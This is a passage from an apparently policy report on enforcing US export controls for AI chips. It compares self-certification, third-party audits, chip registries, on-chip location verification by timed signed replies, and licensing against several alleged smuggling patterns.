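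A video inspection costs less than a visit in person. The auditor directs an employee with a camera around the building and asks to see particular racks, or a sheet of paper with a code on it. These requests make it harder to pass off a recorded or AI-generated video as live. Avellar and Grunewald judge video to be moderately effective and visits in person to be highly effective, but nobody has tested either method against real diverters.

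The two researchers also recommend audits of computing power rented out by cloud companies, based on allocation logs and bills. Before BIS began to regulate such rentals in November 2026, they proposed that cloud companies report the total computation each customer had used. The new rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP concerns capacity instead, so an auditor would have to look for the highest number of chips in use at any one time. Renting 800 H100s to Chinese-headquartered customers for one week exceeds the threshold, while renting them 100 for eight weeks does not, although the total computation could be the same.

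Even honest auditors can miss what nobody has declared. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and failed to detect its secret weapons programme. Data-centre auditors can likewise miss chips that left the United States labelled as "computer parts", because no importer hired an auditor to look for them.

### Chip registries and serial-number counts

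A registry would give auditors the list of chips they need for random checks. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and every later sale. If an operator received 10,000 chips, reported selling 400 and scrapped 45, an auditor should find 9,555.

The registry would also make implausible explanations easier to spot. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year, or 45 in every 10,000. An operator that claimed to have scrapped 500 out of 10,000 in a year would need to explain why its rate was so much higher. But one centre is limited evidence for a general rule, and chips in heavier use may fail more often.

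With a registry, BIS could also inspect chips without visiting the data centre. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff there would examine each chip and return it, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit. This would save travel, and replicas would not help the owner much if staff could recognise them. Each embassy would still need secure storage and trained staff.

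Serial numbers are useful only if they stay with the right chip, so an ordinary sticker is not enough. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power, recommends identifiers that are hard to forge and that ideally make the chip inoperable if someone removes them.

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill a registry. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports that one group wanted exporters to notify BIS of advanced chip exports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine compulsory reporting by owners with several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. Comparing the two sets of records would reveal owners that had not reported, much as a bank's report reveals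 interest that a taxpayer has not declared. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), factories in the chip supply chain would register with a central verifier, and international inspectors could install their own cameras in data centres.

BIS could create a registry under its existing powers but may not have the resources to enforce it, according to *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. If nobody checked the entries, they would be just more self-certifications. Resales between foreign companies would be the hardest to record accurately, because BIS would often have to rely on the seller, the buyer or a foreign government to report them.

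### Audits in licences, bills and court orders

Few of these ideas have become law. As of September 2026, the United States had no system for accrediting export auditors, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It does already require an outside laboratory to test H200-class chips sold to China. No company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control the laboratory, according to a summary on JD Supra. But the exporter certifies to BIS that the testing takes place, according to the Federal Register (2026), so even this check relies partly on self-certification.

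The validated end-user scheme for data centres comes closest to making audits a condition of supply, although American officials do the inspections. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant normally has to list its current and potential customers and agree to on-site reviews. Once approved, it reports to BIS every six months. Avellar and Grunewald note that it must also keep inventory logs, which ordinary buyers don't have to do. BIS could add similar terms to the licences it now requires for Southeast Asia and Brazil, and let accredited auditors make most of the visits.

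A broader proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips within a year of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and by November negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill. One permitted mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company that knows the date can prepare for the audit. The objection is sound, though Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise.

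A larger problem is that the anti-smuggling bill makes audits optional. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a company's own statement about where its chips are could also satisfy the requirement. If the Commerce Department chose that option, the bill would add another signed statement to those that buyers already provide.

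Courts and agencies can also impose a monitor on a company that has broken the law. The company pays, but the court or agency chooses or approves the monitor, as BIS did with ZTE's outside compliance team. This reduces the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. But the monitor comes too late to prevent the first offence.

The table sets out the main arrangements.

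| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | What the inspector checks | How often | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export auditors (proposal) | The importer hires a BIS-accredited firm | Servers on site | About 70 visits a month per million chips | The auditor reports to BIS |
| Return requests (proposal) | BIS or an auditor picks the chips; payment not settled | Single chips, by serial number | Not settled; 24 to 48 hours' notice | Investigation or site visit |
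| Audits of sellers' customer checks (proposal) | The exporter obtains a report from an accredited firm | The file on each customer | For each customer above a set size | BIS staff review high-risk cases |
| Audits of rented computing power (proposal) | Not settled | Allocation logs and bills | Twice a year | Not settled |
| Validated data centres (in force) | US officials | The site, customers and security | Reports every six months; visits as needed | BIS can withdraw approval |
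| Court-ordered monitors (in use) | A court or agency picks or approves; the offender pays | The compliance programme | Regular reports, often for years | New penalties, or a suspended one takes effect |

Audits of customer checks are the least intrusive of these, but probably also the easiest to pass with paperwork alone, because an auditor can confirm that a seller collected every form without checking whether the forms are true. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that an audit is only as reliable as the documents behind it, and classifies end-use certificates as self-representations that need corroboration.

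### Objections to auditing AI hardware

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that the inspections would cost $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or about 0.005 per cent of what the chips cost. That works out at $3,000 a visit ($2.5 million ÷ 840 visits), which looks too low for a trip abroad and a day or two of skilled work. But even at $30,000 a visit, the inspections would cost about 0.05 per cent of the purchase price each year, or $150 for a $300,000 server, which few buyers would notice.

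Access is harder abroad, where an American official needs the host government's permission to enter a data centre, though a private auditor can enter under a contract with the operator. If the operator refuses an audit, BIS can stop further exports to it, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud company but not to one that already has all the chips it wants. The contract would not cover chips sold before the audit requirement, or chips resold to a company that never agreed to it. Avellar and Grunewald accept that tracing chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without agreements between governments.

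China is the extreme case, because an auditor sent there to count H200s could be taking a personal risk. In 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence company, and detained five of its staff.

Foreign operators also worry about trade secrets. A commentary from Fudan University criticised a draft American licensing rule for projects with more than 1,000 chips, arguing that applicants would have to disclose highly sensitive commercial information in a largely one-way process. This concern is partly justified for audits of rented computing power, which require customer records. An independent auditor could limit what is disclosed by examining the records on site and telling BIS only whether the operator had crossed the threshold. Audits that count chips require much less disclosure, since serial numbers contain no information about a customer's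 software.

A shortage of experts would probably slow the start of an audit programme but not prevent it. If each pair of inspectors visited one site a week for 48 weeks a year, 140 inspectors could make the 3,360 visits needed for four million chips. The big testing and accounting firms employ far more people than that, although they would have to train inspectors to tell a working AI server from a replica. Gujarat's audit teams had the necessary skills, with degrees in engineering and chemistry, but still filed false reports.

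A diverter could still capture the auditor, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did by arranging a "friendly" one. Random assignment makes this harder, but the sums at stake are far larger than in Gujarat, and a firm that expects to gain $20 million from a diversion can afford a large bribe. If an audit company would lose $50 million in future business when caught, and re-checks expose a false report one time in five, lying would cost it an expected $10 million. Few diverters would pay that much. But the company's inspector may have only a job to lose and could accept far less. BIS could send two inspectors from different companies, so that a diverter would have to bribe both without knowing in advance who they were.

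## On-chip verification: how it works and what tests show

An auditor has to travel to a data centre, and servers can be moved out the day after the visit. With on-chip verification, chips would send regulators evidence of their identity and location over the internet, every day if necessary. A secret key inside the chip can establish which chip is responding, and the response time gives a rough indication of where it is.

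### A signature from the chip

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips each contain a unique private key, a secret number that stays inside the chip in normal use. The chip can use this key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging the signature would require the private key.

Remote attestation, a cryptographically signed report by a device about itself, uses the key in four steps.

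1. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip computes a digest of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Any change to the firmware changes the digest.
3. The chip signs the random number and the digest together and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the digest with the manufacturer's list of approved firmware.

The random number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless. A correct reply shows that a particular, genuine chip is switched on and running approved firmware.

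A replica with a copied label has no key, so it cannot sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming with a signature from the powered-on chip. An inspector on site would then no longer have to recognise a good replica by eye.

Hardware protections can fail, especially when an adversary has the chip. Even when they work, the signature does not show where the chip is, because a chip would sign the same way in Shenzhen as in Singapore.

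### Timing the reply

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to finding a chip. Its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Operators would also probably have to install antennas, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Most proposals instead use "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

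No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the chip can be no further away than

½ × *t* × *v*.

Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within

½ × 0.010 × 300,000 = 1,500 km.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip between them would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 through fibre, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds is not in Shenzhen.

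A cautious regulator would use the larger radius, since some links are faster than ordinary fibre but none is faster than light. The measured time also includes how long the chip takes to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre radius, so slow signing makes the limit looser but still valid.

Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is about 330 km from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule Nanning out. Vietnam is also a route on which C4ADS found shipments of restricted chips. The countries where a location check matters most may therefore need several landmarks close to their data centres. The chip must then lie where all the landmarks' circles overlap, which can be a much smaller area than any single circle.

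### When the reply is slow or missing

A fast reply can show that a chip is not in a prohibited location, but a slow reply proves very little either way. A 30-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore is compatible with the chip being anywhere within 3,000 km by fibre. It could be in Shenzhen, or across the road from the server behind a congested network. The operator can also add delay.

A regulator can get around this by putting the burden of proof on the owner, so that BIS would not have to prove that a chip had gone to China. Each chip would have to respond to a nearby landmark at regular intervals, quickly enough to show that it was still in the approved country. Any chip that failed would go on a list for investigation.

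Many of the chips on that list would be silent for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, a repair or a network closed off from the internet. Suppose that 500 of a million chips have been diverted and that 1 per cent of the others are silent on a given day. The list would hold about 10,500 chips, of which only about 5 per cent were diverted. If 95 per cent of the others respond again within a month, the list shrinks to about 1,000 chips, half of them diverted. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator should check how long a chip has been silent before sending anyone to look for it.

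*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly judges that timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and feasible way to verify location. It also warns that such systems have "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention.

One of those shortcomings is that the check reveals little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip cannot respond until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. A deadline for the first response, perhaps 60 days after delivery, would help. But data centres often open late, so a diverter could blame a missed deadline on construction delays.

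### What the tests found

Alpay and Alpay (2026) ran the most detailed location tests, reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented machines from cloud companies and tried to confirm the machines' locations. They had no access to the chips' built-in keys, so they timed replies from the host machine across the public internet, using the fibre formula above. Most of their measuring points belonged to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small devices with published positions. They also tested whether the reply times ruled out a set of false locations.

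| Rented machine | Measuring points used | Radius of the tightest circle | Match with the claimed site | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server in Sofia, Bulgaria | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent with it | 9 of 11 |
| A server with a V100, an older Nvidia chip | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| A server with a B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The B200 result was precise because one measuring point got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was within 79 km of it (½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s). In the Sofia test, the tightest circle covered most of Europe, and the reply times could not rule out Reykjavik. The false locations in that test also included Sydney and Tokyo, which are much easier to exclude than a Chinese city just over the border from Vietnam.

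In the B200 test, the researchers discarded one further measuring point because it returned a time that was physically impossible for its registered position. Somebody had probably registered the wrong place. An enforcement system would need measuring points whose positions have been checked.

Nobody in these tests was trying to cheat. Alpay and Alpay say that a host can refuse to run the program or cut the power, and they recommend the method for cooperative hosts. Timing the host machine doesn't prove that it contains a particular chip, so they combined the location measurement with a "fingerprint" of the chip, based on small differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory.

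In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) test a different kind of fingerprint on the harder task of telling apart chips of the same model. Manufacturing leaves slight differences between chips. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. On 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match from two runs was right every time.

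That result is promising, but the sample was small, and the true error rate for paired runs could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, which would mean 1,500 false alarms in a fleet of 100,000 chips. The researchers have yet to show that fingerprints stay the same after a chip is moved or restarted, or its temperature changes. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by only 1 per cent, the reply time would vary by 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km of fibre, further than from Singapore to Shenzhen. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful for identifying a chip than for locating it.

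Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype, on H100s, of a version that uses the chip's own key. The demonstration used servers rented from Google as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a working system might not need many machines of its own.

### Cost and readiness

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches the estimate in Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while Megaspeed seems to have paid an average of about $34,000 per chip. Unlike the cost of inspections, the cost of the landmarks would barely rise as the number of chips grew.

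The first estimates were lower still. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 report behind much of the current debate, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems a better guide, since the lower estimates cover firmware and servers but not the staff needed to follow up on chips that don't respond.

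Estimates of how soon a system could be ready vary more. Transformer cites an estimate of about six months, and Avellar and Grunewald say timed replies could work within roughly a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years and rates the precision as relatively low. The gap probably reflects how secure each source expects the system to be, since a check that catches careless diverters could be ready much sooner than one that could support a treaty between hostile states.

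### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest product on the market is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's anti-smuggling software, which Nvidia presents mainly as a tool for running data centres efficiently. The operator installs a small program on each server. The program records power use, temperature, workload, faults and firmware versions and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia also collects anonymous data on faults across all the machines, but as it describes the service, BIS has no access.

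Once a day, or on request, the software also performs remote attestation. The chip signs measurements, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This works only on Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the health of older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but cannot attest to their integrity. These include the H200s that the United States is now considering selling to China.

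Nvidia described the software as opt-in when it announced it in December 2025, and now offers it free on request. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing a location check based on reply times to its own servers, starting with Blackwell. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that customers would have to opt in to that too. Nvidia's description of the released product lists no timed location check, although operators can group machines by the site where they enrolled them.

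In his written statement to the Senate, Huang did not say how many chips the software covers or whether it had ever detected a diversion. Without that information, no one can judge whether the software works against smuggling.

### Whose word is it?

Signed replies from a customer's chips give Nvidia real verification because the customer cannot forge a chip's signature, whereas it can write anything on an end-user statement. If Nvidia compared the chips that replied with its shipping records, it would see gaps that a site visit could easily miss.

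The weak point is voluntary participation. A company that plans to send its chips to China will not enrol them, or will enrol only the ones it keeps. An honest company may also decline because it has its own monitoring software or doesn't want to share data with a supplier, so a refusal is only weak evidence of diversion. Nvidia could make enrolment a condition of sale, at least for new cloud companies with large orders.

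BIS is in a weaker position than Nvidia. If Nvidia runs the servers, holds the data and decides what to report, BIS would still have to take Nvidia's word that, for example, all of a customer's chips are in Malaysia, although that claim would rest on better evidence than usual. BIS could ask for the signed replies, which Nvidia could not alter without invalidating the signatures, but Nvidia could leave some out. The reply times come from the landmark's clock, so BIS would also have to trust whoever runs the landmark.

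The knowledge standard also gives a seller a reason to keep such a tool optional and leave the dashboard to the customer, because a seller that could see that 5,000 chips were not reporting would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, and it would need something like the chip registry that other researchers have proposed. With independent servers and compulsory enrolment, neither of which Fleet Intelligence has, on-chip verification would no longer depend on the seller's word.

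### What a location leaves out

Even a perfect location check would verify only one item on an end-user statement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could, at the same location, be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

This is a serious gap because remote use is already common. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November 2026 rule on data centres covers some of this use, but a timed reply would not help BIS enforce it. BIS would instead need customer records that auditors could examine, such as bills and allocation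 logs.

On-chip verification is also hard to add to older chips. A firmware update cannot give a chip a protected key if the manufacturer never built one in. Even if the hardware is suitable, someone has to install the update, and whoever holds a smuggled chip has no reason to. A requirement for new exports would therefore not affect the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates are already in China.

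The Tech Policy Press article goes further, arguing that tracking is not feasible at scale. The tests make that hard to accept for data-centre chips, which sit in a limited number of large, well-connected buildings, but the article's point about users is much stronger.

### The Chip Security Act

No American rule in force requires exported chips to report their location. BIS came close in January 2025, when it made one type of approval for foreign data centres depend on applicants being able to show that chips had not left the intended country. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says BIS named timed replies as one acceptable method. But the approval was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which has since been rescinded. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government only to "explore" location verification.

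Congress may now require more through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a bipartisan companion bill in the House. The original text called for "mechanisms that implement location verification" and gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require them. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. As quoted by Rehman, it requires a mechanism "that enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", to the maximum extent practicable and using techniques feasible when the law takes effect.

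The new wording sets a goal and leaves the method to the Commerce Department. The department could choose timed replies, the toughest option according to Newsroom America, or accept a company's own statement. The mechanism must secure chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would therefore come under the law only when someone next lawfully re-exported or transferred it.

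CSET suggests letting each company use its preferred method during a trial period, after which BIS could require whichever worked best. There is a good case for this flexibility at first, but companies will tend to choose the cheapest method BIS allows, and a signed statement costs almost nothing. BIS would learn far more from a trial that excluded signed statements and required companies to hand over their results, including false alarms.

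In July 2026, negotiators planned to add the bill to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two other measures to limit China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the final push to bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance.

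On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would further restrict China's access to AI chips. The House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one looks likely to pass. If the committee's deadline survives and the bill becomes law this month, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

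### The dispute over back doors

China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether its chips contain back doors, hidden means of access that the United States could use. The Decoder reports that Nvidia denies this. The company also says that its chips have no "kill switch" for disabling them remotely and that building either feature would be a bad idea. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees tracking and back doors as the same problem because both reduce foreign customers' trust in its products.

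A timed location check differs technically from a kill switch because it requires the chip to reply to a message, not to shut down on command. Transformer notes that the Chip Security Act requires neither a kill switch nor a back door. The check gives only a rough location and doesn't reveal the data the chip is processing.

The worry still has some basis, because a location check could become part of a kill switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would go into a restricted mode unless a trusted landmark confirmed they were in an allowed place. Whoever controlled the landmarks could shut down a particular chip by refusing to answer it. The paper's suggested safeguards are to hide each chip's identity from the landmarks or to use landmarks run by several countries. Shared landmarks are more promising, because hiding identities would defeat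 the purpose of export enforcement: BIS needs to know which chip has gone missing. A simpler protection would be a law that allows verification but forbids remote disabling, although foreign governments would have to trust Congress not to change it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that compulsory location features could make the chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. Any new software that communicates with the outside world carries some risk of this. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already transmit a lot of data about temperature and power use, so adding a location check would be a small technical change.

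Fleet Intelligence supports that reply. Nvidia already invites customers to send it far more information than a timed signature would reveal, and it has published its data-collection code so that outsiders can inspect it. It could also publish the code for a location check. But Fleet Intelligence is optional, and a flaw in compulsory firmware would affect every chip at once. That is a good reason to have outside experts test the firmware before the deadline and to keep its functions to a minimum.

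In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing. Nvidia did not comment on his account. Trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, which CAIS Action Fund calls a Catch-22 because only deployment could provide it. BIS could avoid this problem by running a pilot, attaching the check to the licences it now issues for Southeast Asia and counting how many chips respond.

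The commercial objection is harder to settle. If foreign buyers dislike chips that report to an American company or agency, some may turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. CAIS Action Fund argues that verification would instead let BIS approve more exports, because it could catch diversion without refusing whole countries. Since November 2026, buyers in Malaysia have been comparing a chip that reports its location with one that needs a licence and may never arrive. For many of them, a daily signed message would be a small burden in return for faster approval.

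## Which safeguard would have caught which case

A location check can show that servers have left Malaysia, but not who is renting the ones that stay. Every safeguard has similar gaps, so its value depends on what is false in a firm's declaration. The table shows how four safeguards would perform against five patterns of failure, most of them drawn from the cases already described.

Each verdict is a judgement of how likely the safeguard was to raise an alarm within about six months of delivery that was specific enough to stop the next shipment. Several verdicts rest on allegations that no court has tested. Each comes with the fact it depends on.

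The verdicts also assume a good version of each safeguard. Self-certification includes the seller's duty to investigate red flags. BIS assigns the auditor, who picks serial numbers at random from the seller's shipping records. Location checks are compulsory, with independent landmarks and a deadline for each chip's first reply. Licensing follows the November 2026 rule, and officers visit some buyers.

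| Pattern | Self-certification | Third-party audit | On-chip location check | Licensing with government checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front company with inside help (alleged at Super Micro) | Unlikely: insiders allegedly helped write the answers | Likely: many of the chosen servers would have been missing | Likely: a replica cannot sign a reply | Possible: depends on whether officials look beyond the buyer's documents |
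| Shell buyer (alleged in Tampa and Los Angeles) | Possible: an honest seller would question an estate agent's order | Possible: depends on whether an auditor comes before the shell closes | Likely: the chips would not reply from the declared country | Possible: depends on whether anyone applies for a licence |
| Relabelling before export (alleged in Houston) | Unlikely: ordinary computer parts seldom need an end-user statement | Unlikely: no importer would hire an auditor for ordinary parts | Possible: depends on whether chips sold inside the United States must also reply | Unlikely: nobody would apply for a licence |
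| Real data centre serving a forbidden customer remotely | Unlikely: only the operator knows who its customers are | Possible: depends on whether the auditor reads bills and usage logs | Unlikely: the chips are where they should be | Possible: depends on how well BIS traces customers' owners |
| Chip designer hiding its client from the foundry (suspected of Sophgo) | Unlikely: the statement comes from the firm with something to hide | Possible: depends on whether the auditor can follow the finished chips | Unlikely: the designer decides what its own chip reports | Likely: a Chinese designer now needs BIS approval, or the foundry needs a licence |

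### The hardest verdicts

Licensing is rated only "possible" against the alleged Super Micro scheme because a licence officer would have received much the same false documents as the company's compliance team. But a power supply is harder to fake than a lease, and the local electricity company could have told officials whether Company-1 had a connection large enough for the servers it was ordering. If officials had asked, licensing would probably have exposed the scheme before the first large shipment.

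For a shell buyer, the chance of an audit in time depends on the size of the order. At the rate Grunewald proposes, auditors would make about 420 inspections per million chips in six months. If they spread them in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 400 chips can expect

420 × 400 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.17 visits,

which gives it about a 15 per cent chance of seeing an auditor at all. A site with 10,000 chips can expect 4.2 visits, and its chance is over 98 per cent. The proposed rate is therefore well suited to finding most diverted chips, but not to finding small diverters. Visiting every new buyer soon after its first delivery would correct this.

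A licence requirement can also fail against a shell company because a smuggler who buys chips at home and ships them abroad will not apply for a licence. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, allegedly bought its chips from an American supplier. Licensing might have worked better in the case described in the Los Angeles complaint, where the invoice named a customer in Singapore and an officer found nobody at the address. Under the November rule, an honest exporter would have to apply before shipping to such a customer. But BIS makes so few pre-licence checks that it might never have sent an officer to the address.

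Officials can also learn a lot about a buyer without leaving their desks. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade data and corporate records to trace the ownership structure behind Megaspeed. Kondi knew which company to look at, while a licence officer with a pile of applications does not, but the same records would show the officer whether a buyer's owners and business fit its order.

That kind of check is less decisive when the buyer is a real company. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A drug maker may well want AI chips for research, so its line of business alone would not show whether the order was legitimate. The quantity would be more suspicious, because 8,000 chips fill about 1,000 servers and need about 10 megawatts of power.

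No safeguard is rated "likely" to catch relabelling or a forbidden remote customer. Relabelling a chip does not change the key inside it, so a compulsory location check could in principle expose a relabelled H100 in Hong Kong. But the Chip Security Act would apply only when someone exports a chip, and the Houston schemes allegedly disguised the goods in American warehouses before export. To catch them, Congress would have to extend the location checks to chips sold to American buyers, which would put millions of honestly used chips under monitoring. Payment records and tips may be a better way to find this kind of smuggling.

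No prosecution described here concerns remote access alone, which was generally lawful before November 2026. Remote access may become the most important pattern, however. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes cloud access as now the easiest route to restricted computing power, and better checks on the movement of chips would make renting them more attractive. An auditor could use the cloud operator's bills to find a forbidden customer, but if the customer named on the bills was a reseller, the auditor would also need the reseller's records.

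In the foundry case, the "likely" rating for licensing applies to Chinese designers such as Sophgo. Officials might not have discovered that Huawei was the client, but TSMC would have needed their approval of the designer or the shipment before delivering the chips. A front company in Taiwan could still qualify as an "authorized" designer if it hid its Chinese parent, so licensing would rate no better than "possible" in that situation.

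### Why layers can fail together

Combining safeguards looks like an obvious answer to these gaps. How much it helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same cases. Suppose that an audit and a government visit each miss 30 per cent of diversions. If their failures are independent, the share that both miss is

0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent.

If every failure comes from a false inventory that the buyer gives to both the auditor and the officer, both will be deceived in the same cases. The two checks together then still miss 30 per cent, and the second visit costs money without catching anything more.

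Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that the false inventory deceives both inspectors in 20 of every 100 diversions, and that each inspector also misses 10 of the other 80 for unrelated reasons. Each still misses 30 in all. The number that both miss is

20 + 80 × (10 ÷ 80)² ≈ 21.

A third check that also misses 30 per cent of diversions, but does not use the inventory, would cut the 21 missed diversions to about 6. Taking the inventory from the chip manufacturer instead of the buyer could do better without a new check. If this removed the shared error completely, and the 20 cases it affected then resembled the rest, each inspector would miss an eighth of all diversions, and fewer than 2 in 100 would get past both. The numbers are invented, but the example is a reason for BIS to secure its list of serial numbers before it pays for more visits.

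Customs statistics avoid this error because they do not use the buyer's inventory. Deceiving a data-centre inspector would not remove the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, although the gap does not show which company is responsible.

Safeguards can also fail together because they check the same thing. An honest server count and an accurate location check both show where the chips are, so both will clear a data centre that rents every chip to a forbidden customer. According to the table, location checks and licensing have the widest coverage of any pair. For three of the patterns, at least one of the two is likely to detect the violation, and for each of the other two, at least one might. They also rely on different evidence, since a chip's signature does not depend on what the buyer wrote in its licence application.

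### Cost, delay and chips already sold

Published estimates cover only parts of the cost, and none comes from a full-scale programme.

| Safeguard | Cost | Delay to honest buyers | Time to deploy | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Almost nothing | Very little | In use | A signer may have to report later changes |
| Third-party audit | About $2.5 million a year per million chips | None before shipment, if visits come afterwards | 2 to 5 months for BIS to start a programme | Only if the owner agrees or wants more chips |
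| On-chip location check | Under $1 million for firmware; $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks | Very little | Estimates run from six months to four years | Only suitable models whose owners install the update |
| Licensing with government checks | No separate figure for AI chips; BIS requested $450 million for all its work | Up to 90 days, sometimes longer | In force since November 2026 | Covers later transfers, and data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered firms above the threshold |

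The start-up time for audits is Grunewald's estimate for a team of three at BIS. It leaves out the time audit companies would need to hire and train inspectors. The 90 days for licensing come from the export regulations, which require agencies to decide an application or refer it to the president within that time. The count can be paused while officials make a pre-licence check, so the most careful reviews may also take the longest.

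At a million chips, the cost estimates for audits and landmarks overlap. At four million, audits would cost $10 million a year, or about $100 million if each visit cost a more realistic $30,000, while the cost of landmarks would hardly change. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the CSET researchers, Tavenner reports that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Timed replies detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of them.

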